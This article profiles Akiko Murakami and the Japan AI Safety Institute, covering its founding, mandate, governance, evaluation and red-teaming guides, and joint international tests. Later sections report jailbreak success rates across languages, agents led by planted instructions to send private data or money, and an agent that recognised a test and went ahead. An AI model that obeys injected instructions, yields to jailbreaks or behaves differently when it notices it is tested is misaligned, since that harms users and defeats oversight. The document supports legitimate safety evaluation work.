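# Akiko Murakami and the founding of the Japan AI Safety Institute

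## The founding of the institute and Murakami's appointment, 2023–2024

Akiko Murakami, a former IBM researcher in language technology, has directed the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) since the Japanese government opened it on 14 February 2024. She is also a senior data executive at the insurance group Sompo. J-AISI is a government-related body whose staff write guidance on checking AI systems for safety, collect information about AI risk for ministries and companies, and deal with similar bodies abroad.

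Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the Japanese institute with those two. All three are technical government institutions with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their central activity is safety evaluation, which means testing how an AI system behaves when the stakes are high, for example when a user wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They also do research, help write standards, and act as go-betweens for governments and industry.

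Japan fitted the pattern only loosely from the start. J-AISI had announced that it would do no research and development of its own, so Araujo and colleagues expected the British and American institutes to develop the tests and J-AISI to work "downstream", adopting its partners' evaluations.

### From Hiroshima to the launch

Japan held the presidency of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, in 2023. At the Hiroshima summit that May, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida proposed the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks on international rules for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. In October the G7 governments agreed on guiding principles and a voluntary 11-point code of conduct for AI developers, and in December they agreed on a "comprehensive policy framework". Kishida wanted countries outside the G7 to join, and Nordot (2024) reported that a Friends Group for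 that purpose was launched in May 2024.

The model for an institute came from Britain. On 2 November 2023, the second day of its AI Safety Summit, the British government opened what it called the world's first AI safety institute. Its task was to test new types of AI, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Kishida joined the summit online that day, as the Prime Minister's Office of Japan noted in *AI Safety Summit* (2023).

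On 14 December, the digital policy headquarters of the governing Liberal Democratic Party called for a Japanese counterpart in an "emergency proposal", *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言* (2023). The proposal argued that other countries were already looking beyond rule-making to the practical work of making AI safe. It asked the government to quickly create a cross-ministry institute with experts in national security, cybersecurity and AI, and to study legislation that would make companies comply with the planned national AI guidelines.

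A week later Kishida told the AI Strategy Council, the government's panel of outside experts, that Japan would set up the institute around January 2024. According to the Cabinet Office's *第７回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), he explained that awareness of AI safety was growing internationally, that Britain and the United States had created bodies to research it, and that Japan needed one that would work with them, study evaluation methods and draw up standards. The institute opened a few weeks later than planned. The economy ministry, METI, announced the opening and named Murakami as director in *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024).

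### What the institute may and may not do

The founding paper, Japan's Cabinet Office's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の今後の活動について* (2024), sets out a provisional mandate in three parts:

- surveys and standards for safety evaluation, including checking tools, techniques against disinformation, the overlap between AI and cybersecurity, and a possible test environment;
- methods for carrying out evaluations;
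- work with foreign counterparts, above all the British and American institutes.

The Japanese text repeatedly uses the verb "examine". J-AISI's task in the paper was to work out how AI systems should be evaluated, and did not include evaluating any particular system. The first-year timetable was a list of documents to produce. Staff would translate the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST by the end of March and publish a comparison of it with Japan's AI guidelines for business by the end of May. Two guides would follow in the summer, one on evaluation and one on red teaming (testing a system from an attacker's point of view).

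This mandate does not let J-AISI approve products, order companies to change them, or fine anyone. Kenji Hiramoto, the institute's first secretary general, stated on the title slide of a July 2024 lecture on AI regulation, *AIと規制について*, that J-AISI was not a regulatory department and that he was offering only general information (Hiramoto, 2024).

Early plans for the institute went further than its February mandate. Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024* reported that it might serve as an accreditation body for AI companies, which would have given it some power over them. The mandate contains no such role. On accreditation, the Japan AI Safety Institute's June slide deck in English, *AI Safety Institute (AISI)*, listed only support for "consideration of the nature of certification and accreditation". The research role Kishida had spoken of was also reduced,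 and the same deck states that J-AISI "is not an R&D organization".

The remit was wide in subject matter, though. J-AISI set its scope "flexibly" across social impact, governance, AI systems, content and data, which leaves room for hospital diagnostic software as well as the newest chatbots. The British summit had concentrated on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day.

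### Who steers it

A council of senior officials above the institute considers government policy on AI safety. The council is run by the Cabinet Office, which coordinates work across ministries, and was expected to meet two or three times a year, according to the founding paper. J-AISI's own steering committee, which Murakami chairs, sits below the council, decides on the institute's projects and reports upwards. Draft rules of 25 April 2024, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート運営委員会等設置要綱（案）* (2024), call for the committee to meet about once a month and a smaller working-level group to meet about once a week.

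The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) compared this arrangement with others in its status report for 2024. Britain had put policy and technical decisions together inside a ministry. In Japan, the Cabinet Office and the ministries give J-AISI the government's policy, and J-AISI carries out the surveys and works on the methods. Murakami therefore has more authority over the work programme than over the policy behind it. Her freedom to act abroad is also limited, because the founding paper requires J-AISI to consult the ministries before it takes a position with foreign partners and to report back promptly afterwards.

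A secretariat inside IPA, the Information-technology Promotion Agency, handles the institute's daily work. IPA is a public body under METI and the Digital Agency. (It appears as the Innovation Platform Agency in J-AISI's documents of July 2026.) At the start the secretariat had five teams, for planning, technology, frameworks, standards and security. Hiramoto ran it, and already headed the IPA centre that housed the teams. He had worked at the IT company NTT Data and then held several government data posts.

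IPA is also one of five public bodies that take part alongside the ministries. The other four do research: the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, the National Institute of Informatics, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, and RIKEN, a large institute for the natural sciences. They supply the laboratories that J-AISI lacks. Under partnership agreements, they can register relevant projects with J-AISI and publish the results under both their own name and J-AISI's.

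The number of ministries depends on the date and the method of counting. J-AISI and Hiramoto gave ten throughout 2024, counting the Cabinet Secretariat's national security and cybersecurity offices separately. Officials from the health, agriculture and transport ministries then appear in the minutes of the council's March 2025 meeting (Cabinet Office of Japan, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第３回）議事要旨*, 2025). That would make thirteen, but in May the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) gave the total as twelve because it counted the two Cabinet Secretariat offices as one. The institute's English introduction, issued in July 2026, also gives twelve (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026).

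### Murakami's career and her two posts

Murakami joined IBM's Tokyo research laboratory in April 1999. According to her biography at Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, *Akiko Murakami*), she spent 16 years researching natural language processing (getting computers to handle human language), social analysis and text mining (extracting patterns from large bodies of text). She then spent five years as an architect on Watson, IBM's family of commercial AI products. In 2015 she also founded IT DART, a volunteer group that applies information technology to disaster response, and until March 2024 she lectured part-time at Kyoto University's Disaster Prevention Research Institute.

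In April 2021 she moved to Sompo Japan, the group's non-life insurer, to work on its digital transformation. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2024) lists her as chief digital officer from April 2022 and chief data officer from April 2024, two months after she became head of J-AISI. In 2025 she also became group chief data officer at the parent company, Sompo Holdings.

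At the council's first meeting, on 29 February 2024, Murakami told officials that she would direct J-AISI while keeping her job at Sompo Japan. Japan's Cabinet Office documented the speech, her earliest on record as director, in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）関係府省庁等連絡会議（第１回）議事要旨* (2024). She presented her career as a qualification, saying that she had known AI as a researcher, a software developer and a corporate user, and could draw on contacts in all three fields. She added that her job at Sompo Japan involved dealing daily with the risks of using generative AI.

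Her aims for the institute were partly industrial. She wanted Japan to learn from the countries that were ahead and then take a lead itself. She also wanted J-AISI to help Japan's AI industry compete internationally and to let people in Japan use the most advanced technology without worry. At the same meeting, Sanae Takaichi, then the minister for science and technology policy, asked the ministries to help J-AISI with staff.

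### First public positions

On 4 April 2024, seven weeks into the job, Murakami set out her views at greater length in a roundtable with Yutaka Matsuo, a University of Tokyo professor who chairs the AI Strategy Council, and Chizuru Suga, who headed METI's digital economy division. Japan Spotlight, the magazine of the Japan Economic Foundation, published the discussion that spring. The moderator, Masakazu Toyoda, opened by saying he had heard some people rank generative AI with the internal combustion engine or the internet, and others call it a devilish invention comparable to the nuclear bomb. None of the three guests took up the comparison with the bomb.

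When asked about the drawbacks of AI, Murakami named three. Generated news and images may mislead people. A company cannot fully control what a generative system produces, so the system may state falsehoods for which the company is liable. And when an automated car kills someone, it is unclear who is responsible. She said the list could go on without end, but that not using AI is also a risk, because Japan's workforce is shrinking and companies that avoid AI out of fear will fall behind rivals that use it. In her view, people overestimate dangers they do not understand, so it is useful to identify where the risks actually arise and explain them in terms non-researchers can follow.

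Her view of regulation followed from this. She thought complete freedom can make companies afraid, because nobody has told them where the danger begins. Guidelines work like guardrails: a company that can see the edge can drive with more confidence. As her "personal opinion", she said that the gap between passing a law and enforcing it is too long for a technology that moves this fast. She preferred guidelines that state the government's current thinking and are regularly updated, with input from companies and academics. In the English text Murakami, speaking as director, says "We will not move to major regulations that would stop innovation", which reads like a pledge by J-AISI. The Japanese original, Japan Spotlight's *AIは、人間の敵か味方か？* (2024), has no "we", and the sentence before it is about Japan's position. The statement reads more naturally as a description of national policy, which J-AISI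 has no power to set.

Murakami wanted J-AISI to be largely a clearing house for information. Rules differ between countries and keep changing, and she thought it wasteful for every Japanese exporter to track them alone. She wanted companies to pass what they learned to the government, which would share it with all of them, while J-AISI worked with ministries to unify the guidelines and with foreign institutes to learn about developments abroad. She drew on her years at IBM, where she was surprised by how readily American firms exchanged information with rivals on matters outside competition, something she said Japanese firms were very bad at.

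Suga largely agreed. She too wanted companies and countries to pool what they know about risks, and she hoped J-AISI would become a centre for that joint work. Matsuo instead emphasised the need for technical research into what data a model has learned from and how to stop it from producing dangerous or discriminatory output, which J-AISI's mandate leaves to others. He also doubted that information was what companies lacked most. Managers freeze, he said, when a lawyer tells them that something might be illegal. If they ask whether a language model trained on personal information is itself personal information, the lawyers can only reply that it may be, and the project stops. He wanted the government to create precedents that gave more definite answers than guidelines normally do, with legal experts' comments attached, so that no individual manager had to carry the responsibility.

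Matsuo called Japan "completely behind" in digital technology, while Murakami called it "a little behind". She saw an opportunity in her former field because Japanese engineers have to think about two languages from the start, which makes it easier for them to add a third.

Murakami (2024) gave a fuller account of risk in *日本のAI戦略を支えるAI安全性についてとAI Safety Instituteのご紹介*, the slides for a talk on 17 October. She took her definition of safety from an international standard: "Freedom from risk which is not tolerable." This definition allows for risk that people are prepared to accept. Her two opening cases were a Belgian man who killed himself after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot about climate change, and a man in Japan whom police suspected of using generative AI to build ransomware. She divided AI's risks into technical ones, such as misjudgement, bias and invented facts, and social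 ones, such as invasion of privacy, political misuse, concentration of power and environmental damage. Companies also face legal and reputational risks.

Her October slides were more even-handed about legislation than her remarks in April. She contrasted the EU and Canada, which were pursuing binding rules across all sectors, with the United States and Japan, which issued guidelines sector by sector. She also included a Cabinet Office slide that described both Europe and America as seeking a mixture of the two, and noted that the Japanese government had set up a study group on AI legislation. Japan's parliament passed an AI Act the following year.

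In the same talk, Murakami said the American institute had about 30 people and aimed for 80, while the British one had 100 and planned to hire many engineers. She repeated that J-AISI did no research and development itself. She said it would next pick out fields in which Japan is strong, such as factories, robots and healthcare, collect case studies from ministries and partner bodies, and have results ready for the international meetings in November and February.

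## The evaluation and red-teaming guides, 2024–2025

One of J-AISI's first publications was a "crosswalk", produced with NIST, that compared Japan's AI Guidelines for Business with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The Japanese guidelines, which two ministries issued on 19 April 2024, give companies ten principles for developing and using AI. The NIST framework is their voluntary American counterpart. J-AISI and NIST compared the two because a Japanese exporter that followed one had no easy way to show how much of the other it had covered.

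The first stage ran from February to April 2024 and dealt with definitions. NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair. NIST's *Crosswalk 1* sets its definitions beside the Japanese principles. A company that compared only the matching headings would miss a difference in how the two classify robustness, a system's ability to keep performing when conditions change. NIST treats it as part of "valid and reliable", while Murakami's June 2025 lecture slides list it among the Japanese guidelines' safety concerns.

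In the second stage, from May to August, reviewers compared how the two documents use the concepts, topic by topic. Some entries read "No differences noted", which NIST explains means that the reviewers identified no major conceptual difference, though differences may still exist. A company therefore cannot treat compliance with one document as proof of compliance with the other.

Murakami saw a wider use for the method, because other countries can compare their guidelines with the same American framework. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* includes later comparisons with a Korean guidebook and a Singaporean testing framework, so a Japanese company can use the NIST framework to match a Korean recommendation to Japan's guidelines.

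J-AISI released the second comparison on 18 September 2024, the same day as its evaluation guide (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025). Despite the shared date, J-AISI's summary of the guide does not list the comparison as a source. It lists the NIST framework itself, along with British and Singaporean publications.

### The evaluation guide

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) published version 1.10 of its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* on 28 March 2025, adding test questions for systems that handle images. The guide is for companies that develop AI or provide it as part of a product or service. It covers systems built around a large language model, the technology behind chatbots.

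J-AISI defines AI safety broadly, as a state in which safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency are maintained, based on a human-centred approach, to reduce AI's risks to society. It drew these six elements, counting the human-centred approach, from the ten principles in the business guidelines. It started with the seven that are tasks for everyone in the supply chain, then set accountability aside because a company achieves it largely by checking the other six and making clear who is responsible for what.

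The elements have specific meanings:

- **Human-centric:** AI must not violate human rights, and should extend what people can do.
- **Safety:** AI should not harm people's lives, bodies, minds or property, or the environment.
- **Fairness:** companies should try to remove unfair bias, and judge whether any bias they cannot avoid is acceptable.
- **Privacy protection:** companies should respect privacy and obey the relevant laws.
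- **Ensuring security:** nobody should be able to alter or stop the system by tampering with it.
- **Transparency:** companies should keep the system open to checking and give people reasonable information about it.

These elements are too general to test directly, so J-AISI derived ten evaluation perspectives from them.

| Evaluation perspective | What the company should aim for | Related elements |
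|---|---|---|
| Control of toxic output | The system withholds offensive language and information that helps with crime or terrorism | Human-centric, safety, fairness |
| Prevention of misinformation, disinformation and manipulation | The system has a way of checking facts and does not manipulate users' decisions | Human-centric, safety, transparency |
| Fairness and inclusion | Output contains no harmful bias, and all users can understand it | Human-centric, fairness, transparency |
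| Addressing high-risk use and unintended use | High-risk uses protect people's safety and rights, and use for the wrong purpose causes no serious harm | Human-centric, safety |
| Privacy protection | The system protects data according to its importance | Privacy protection |
| Ensuring security | Attacks and configuration errors do not leak secrets or disrupt the system | Ensuring security |
| Explainability | Users can see the grounds for an output, as far as is technically reasonable | Transparency |
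| Robustness | Output stays stable when input is hostile, garbled or mistaken | Safety, transparency |
| Data quality | Data are in a suitable state, and the company keeps track of their origin | Safety, fairness, transparency |
| Verifiability | Records allow people to check how the system works and how the company built it | Transparency |

Each perspective comes with examples of risks and test questions. Some questions are precise, such as whether an answer changes when the tester alters a personal attribute that should make no difference. Others are more open, such as the one for toxic output, where the evaluator measures how aggressive the system's language is and asks whether the score is a problem. J-AISI leaves it to the company to decide what counts as a problem. This makes the guide usable in many industries, but two companies could test the same chatbot under all ten perspectives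 and reach opposite conclusions.

The main evaluators are the managers in charge of developing or providing the system. J-AISI expects most evaluation to happen in-house and recommends bringing in experts who did not work on the system. It sees outside evaluators as a useful complement and hopes a practice like financial auditing will develop.

Before there is a product, developers check the training data and then the finished language model. Providers check the whole system after building the model into it, and they keep checking while people use it because a connected database or outside service can change the answers. Software can do part of this work, but the rest requires red teaming, inspection of logs and settings, and a review of the company's policies and staff training.

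Version 1.10 deals mainly with direct effects on users. J-AISI left out most effects on wider society because experts in Japan and abroad had not settled how to evaluate them. It published a separate report on social impacts in October 2025.

J-AISI wrote the current edition, version 1.20, dated 7 July 2026, in response to the spread of AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence. Staff collected more than 200 descriptions of risks from 34 publications. They kept the ten perspectives and added two under the heading "observation and control". The first, autonomous behaviour, is about keeping an agent to its goal. The second, interaction with the external environment, is about preventing it from leaking information, sending harmful requests or, if it operates machinery, injuring anyone. The new test questions include whether a company can observe and control an agent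 that deletes files or gives itself wider access rights.

### The red-teaming guide

Checklists predict poorly how a system will withstand a deliberate attack, so J-AISI published a companion guide on red teaming on 25 September 2024. It issued a fuller version, *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), on 31 March 2025. For the new version, J-AISI red-teamed a system that uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. J-AISI chose this design because Japanese companies were likely to adopt it, according to the summary of the revision. It then published the detailed procedure and sample reports in Japanese.

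The red-teaming exercise has 15 steps in three stages. In the first, planning and preparation, managers approve the exercise, find the budget and form a red team. The team studies the system, decides on the scope, prepares a test environment and agrees whom to contact if something goes wrong. In the second stage, the team works out what could go badly for this particular business, designs tests for those scenarios, runs them and keeps records. The third stage is reporting and improvement.

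A red team normally includes an attack planner and experts in the field where the company uses the system. For health care, J-AISI suggests doctors, pharmacists, nurses and lawyers as the experts. The attack planner needs expertise in AI and conventional security, and must be independent of the system's manager, who supplies technical information and a test environment. Senior management oversees the exercise, and risk managers help to judge how a failure would affect the business.

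The attack planner writes the first of two reports, which sets out the test conditions, the scenarios, the evidence for each successful attack and whether the system's operators noticed it. Colleagues check this report for factual errors. The system's manager then writes a final report that adds the likely business damage and possible remedies, and draws up an improvement plan for management to approve. If the team finds a serious and urgent weakness, it tells colleagues without waiting for either report.

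The manager whose product is under test also allocates the budget and writes the final report, which gives them a good deal of influence. J-AISI protects the independence of the attack planner, but a company that wanted a more independent verdict would have to send the planner's report to senior management unchanged.

The first exercise should normally take place before release, and later ones periodically or after changes such as a model update. J-AISI acknowledges that a language model can respond differently to the same input, so an attack that fails once may succeed later. Teams should therefore decide in advance what counts as success and how many times to repeat each test. It also acknowledges that even if every test attack fails, a real attacker with more time may succeed.

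### An illustration: an insurer's chatbot

The following example illustrates the two guides, using an invented insurer, chatbot and results. The company sells home insurance and wants a chatbot to answer questions about cover and the progress of claims. It rents a language model from another firm and connects it to its policy documents and claims records. According to Murakami's slides, a company that builds a product on someone else's model still has to take safety measures as a provider.

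The manager begins with misinformation. Claims staff write 300 questions with correct answers, each tied to a clause in a policy. Testers compare the chatbot's answers with that set and with the clauses it looked up. The evidence consists of the questions, the answers, the scores and the staff's judgement of each mistake. The chatbot wrongly tells customers that their policies cover flood damage, which matters more than most mistakes because it could cost the company money. In a real case included in Murakami's slides, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The airline had argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's mistake.

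For fairness, testers send the same claim enquiry several times and change only the customer's age, sex or nationality. They also check that non-specialists can understand the replies. For robustness, they rephrase questions and add typing errors. For explainability, they check whether the chatbot shows the customer the relevant clause. For verifiability, they check whether staff can use the logs to reconstruct a disputed conversation six months later. The manager also tests an unintended use, such as a customer asking for medical advice after an accident.

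Testing privacy and security requires a red team. An outside security specialist, a claims handler and an insurance lawyer agree that they most want to prevent one customer from obtaining another's claims history. They test for this on a copy of the system filled with fictitious customers. In 3 of 50 attempts, the chatbot reveals details from another customer's file. The team keeps the logs and screenshots and records the account settings so that others can repeat the tests.

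The specialist tells the manager the same day, and the insurer removes the claims function from the planned release as an emergency measure. A filter that blocks claim numbers in replies could help temporarily, but the lasting fix is to give the chatbot access only to the logged-in customer's records. The team then runs the 50 tests again. To fix the flood-damage error, the insurer corrects the document search and adds similar questions to its regular tests. Neither guide sets a passing score, so if the results are still poor, management has to decide whether to delay the launch.

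### The open-source evaluation tool

In practice, the insurer would have had to write all those questions itself. J-AISI noted in its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) that turning the guides into test items and data took specialist knowledge and trial and error, which hindered the spread of safety evaluation. In September 2025 it released aisev, a free evaluation tool with a dataset based on the two guides. The source code is public, so companies can adapt both the software and the questions.

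This kind of software can send a large set of questions to a system and score the replies. The evaluation guide describes scoring them by searching for forbidden words or phrases, or by having a second language model judge them. J-AISI cautions that tools can hardly cover every perspective automatically. People still have to decide which risks matter in their business and what result is acceptable, review company policies, and choose the remedy. They also have to check the software's findings, because many of the successes that automated attack tools report are false.

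Many testing tools already existed when J-AISI developed aisev. Its red-teaming guide lists eight, including Inspect from the British institute, Project Moonshot from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and PyRIT from Microsoft. J-AISI had studied Inspect and Moonshot when preparing its evaluation guide, so they influenced aisev at least indirectly, through the guides. Aisev adds test material that follows J-AISI's own perspectives. J-AISI also planned to show aisev to foreign counterparts as an example of the Japanese approach.

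In October 2025 J-AISI set up a task force of about ten companies to comment on the tool. The companies discussed how well it matched the problems in their own businesses, and J-AISI planned to use their comments to improve it from April 2026. About 100 people attended a public meeting on the work in February 2026.

### Trials in health care and robotics

In March 2025, J-AISI formed the Business Demonstration Working Group to work out with companies the details that a general guide cannot specify, such as what a safe answer is in a hospital or what a robot should do when a person steps in front of it. More than 30 organisations joined its four subgroups, which cover health care, robotics, data quality and conformity assessment (checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard). According to Murakami's May 2025 slides, the group planned to produce test scenarios, guidance and datasets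 for each industry, which J-AISI would then use to improve its general guides.

The subgroups chose use cases, ran evaluations and demonstrations, and presented their work at two meetings the following year. The status report describes these activities without giving test scores or identifying the weaknesses participants found. It therefore provides little evidence of how well the approach worked, though it is good evidence that companies tried it.

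The health care work seems to have led J-AISI to draw up a guide to the risks of generative AI in medicine, according to an automated news summary from April 2026 (AI News NQ Analysis, 2026). The robotics group raised awareness with a video and an exhibit at the International Robot Exhibition, but neither involved any testing. Since July 2026, J-AISI's general guide has covered AI agents that operate machinery, but J-AISI attributes that revision to its review of published research, not to the robotics trials.

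### Murakami's case for safety as a route to adoption

In 2024 Murakami had said that not using AI was also a risk. In May and June 2025 she said that avoiding AI out of fear was the biggest risk of all. She had already cited Japan's shrinking workforce, and in her lecture slides she added that the country's labour productivity was the lowest in the G7 in 2023. She described Japanese companies as conservative and inclined to follow precedent, and argued that they would use more AI and innovate faster if J-AISI could assure them it was safe.

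Her argument depends on the distinction between the Japanese words *anzen* (safety) and *anshin* (reassurance). *Anzen* is the absence of intolerable risk, the sense of safety she had used in 2024, and engineers can work towards it. *Anshin* is freedom from worry and is largely subjective. Murakami thought companies needed both, so J-AISI should give them technical methods for using AI safely and information that lets them use it without anxiety. She called the two guides a first step.

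She also wrote that people have a right to know whether a company or public office is using sound AI when it decides on an insurance payment or a subsidy. The insurance example comes from her own industry. The guides are voluntary and give customers no way to enforce that right.

Murakami supported her case with two 2025 surveys by JIPDEC, a Japanese foundation that promotes digital technology, one of them conducted with the research firm ITR. More than 45% of companies were using generative AI at work, but they worried about leaks and wrong answers. Private use had grown since the previous year, although consumers also worried about accuracy. These figures show that many people and companies adopt AI despite real worries, which weakens the idea that fear is the main obstacle. To test Murakami's claim, a researcher would need to follow hesitant companies and see whether those that used the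 guides adopted AI sooner than those that did not.

The participation figures offer some support. Companies joined the working group and the task force without being legally required to, so they evidently wanted help with evaluation. But J-AISI's reason for building aisev suggests that written guidance was not enough, even for companies willing to use it. The guides also do not answer the legal questions Matsuo raised at the 2024 roundtable. The companies that volunteer for a working group on AI safety are probably not the fearful ones Murakami most wanted to persuade.

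## Japan in the international network of AI safety institutes, 2024–2026

J-AISI has worked to make countries' tests of AI systems comparable, which similar published guides don't guarantee, mainly through a network of government AI safety bodies that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The United States convened the network and initially chaired it, with the United Kingdom as secretariat, according to Murakami's slides for a July 2025 lecture, *世界のAI安全性の動きとAIセーフティーインスティテュートについて*. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

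Murakami's slides date the first meeting to 10–11 November. Akinai (2026) gives 20–21 November in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*. The later dates fit better with J-AISI's notice of the network's mission statement, which J-AISI posted on 20 November. In that statement, the members promised to share research on AI risks, build common testing practices, work towards compatible guidance and help other countries take part.

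| Meeting | Date | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | November 2024 | Mission statement and a first joint test |
| Paris | February 2025 | Early findings from the second joint test |
| Vancouver | July 2025 | Reports on the second and third joint tests |
| San Diego | December 2025 | New name, with Britain as coordinator |
| India | February 2026 | Talks on running the network, days after a list of agreed points |
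| Seoul | July 2026 | First best-practice document |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. MLex covered the change in 2025 under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*. The UK government's press release of 9 December 2025, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, reported that members had confirmed the new name in San Diego the week before and that Britain became coordinator as part of the same changes. The Japan AI Safety Institute also places the agreement in San Diego. Murakami's slides of May 2026, *AISIの活動紹介*, date the new name to February 2026 and the start of British coordination to November 2025, but both dates look wrong.

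### Testing safeguards in ten languages

The Korea AI Safety Institute lists the United States, Britain, Singapore and Japan as the leaders of the joint testing programme. For the first test, the four countries chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and three standard benchmarks for mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge. The exercise showed that several countries could test one model in several languages, but that they needed to align their methods.

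The second test, which ran up to February 2025, dealt with safety. The teams wanted to know whether safeguards that work in English hold up in other languages, and whether a language model can grade the results reliably. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists Murakami as a contributor. Its summary names Singapore as the leader, while the Japanese team's chapter describes Japan and Singapore as joint leaders.

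They tested two models with openly available weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts, though some languages had only part of it:

- 400 from AILuminate, a benchmark by the industry group MLCommons, on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime;
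- 251 adapted from Meta's CyberSecEval, on jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its instructions or safeguards;
- 48 from AnswerCarefully, on private and sensitive information.

AnswerCarefully comes from Japan's National Institute of Informatics, one of J-AISI's partner bodies. The Japanese team translated it for the other participants and supplied Japanese versions of the other two sets. Singapore ran the tests in every language, and Japan independently reran the Japanese ones. A third language model then assessed whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Human graders checked these assessments and overrode them when they disagreed.

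On average, the graders accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, but every language stayed within roughly 10–15% of the English result. The weakest area was jailbreaking, where at least one model gave an acceptable response only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Privacy was an exception, with both models doing worse in English than in their best other language.

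In J-AISI's own tests, jailbreaking attacks succeeded more often in Japanese than in English. The success rates were 63.7% in Japanese and 26.3% in English for one model, and 33% and 23% for the other. On AnswerCarefully, the first model scored slightly higher in Japanese (91.7%) than in English (89.6%), but the test used so few prompts that this is a difference of one response.

These scores come from two models available in early 2025, mostly with a single run per language, and are a poor guide to current systems. The findings about grading remain more useful. The automated judge and the human graders disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, and most often in Japanese, at 18.9%. The disputed responses typically opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked about DNA testing it. The model explained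 what the test required and suggested consulting a lawyer. The automated judge accepted the response because of the warning, while the human grader rejected it because the detail seemed to endorse the test.

In J-AISI's figures for the 400 AILuminate prompts in Japanese, human graders found 81 of one model's responses unacceptable, and the judge caught 41 of them. For the other model, it caught 11 of 30. It never rejected a response that the human graders had accepted, and J-AISI concluded that it showed promise as a screening tool. That conclusion seems generous, because although a company could trust the judge's rejections, it would still need people to review everything the judge passed, which was around 90% or more of the responses.

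The real gap may be even wider, because the Japanese graders could see the automated verdicts and the model's name as they worked. J-AISI recommended hiding both in future. It also found that certain models often answered Japanese prompts in English. These answers made up 62% of the outputs in its AILuminate test, and the teams had no clear rule for scoring them.

Translation also caused problems. The Canadian team, which graded the Cantonese responses by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, found that some prompts no longer tested anything. One concerned the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which expired in Canada in 2016. The participants concluded that testers should adapt prompts to each country instead of translating them literally.

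### Testing AI agents

The third exercise, completed by July 2025, was about AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. Japan took part in the one led by Singapore, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Britain led the other, on cybersecurity.

In the first strand, two unnamed models acted as agents on nearly 160 tasks in nine languages, using simulated tools. Some users asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. Others made a harmless request, but the agent came across a planted instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. In the remaining tasks nobody meant harm, but the agent could still cause it, for example by posting a list of tweets without noticing that one contained a password. Human graders and two other language models judged everything the agent did, including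 its intermediate steps.

The agents passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. Many of the failures were not dangerous, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not carry it out. The French team therefore found an overall pass rate extremely difficult to interpret and recommended a separate score for each kind of task.

The Japanese results support that advice. When users made harmful requests, the better agent passed 44% of the tasks in Japanese and 49% in English. On harmless requests that were easy to mishandle, it passed 72% in Japanese and 68% in English. The automated judge was too lenient with this agent on the harmful requests in Japanese, passing 57.8%. It was too strict on the planted instructions, passing 28.9% where the human graders passed 58%. Testers therefore could not fix both errors by adjusting every score by the same amount.

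Some agents also recognised that they were in a simulation. One agent, told to invent an identity and apply for a US social security number, called the task an exercise and went ahead. A test with unconvincing tools may therefore reveal little about how an agent would behave with a real bank account or inbox.

In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, the EU and Australia gave two other models hacking puzzles and changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark affected success most. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes output more random, lowered one model's success rate but did not change the other's. Two institutes using different settings could therefore rank the same models differently.

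Singapore and South Korea continued the work on data leaks without Japan. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes their joint test of agents on 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee, in more realistic conditions.

### What the members agreed

On 13 February 2026, three days before the India AI Impact Summit opened, the network published eight points of agreement and five open questions. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agreed that evaluators should:

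- decide what an evaluation is for before starting;
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
- choose settings that suit the aim, which may be a model's best performance or its ordinary use;
- check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- give estimates of uncertainty and make the tests realistic;
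- consider different languages and cultures.

The last point matches the work Japan had helped to lead. The list describes good practice, but it sets no passing score and does not require any member to test anything.

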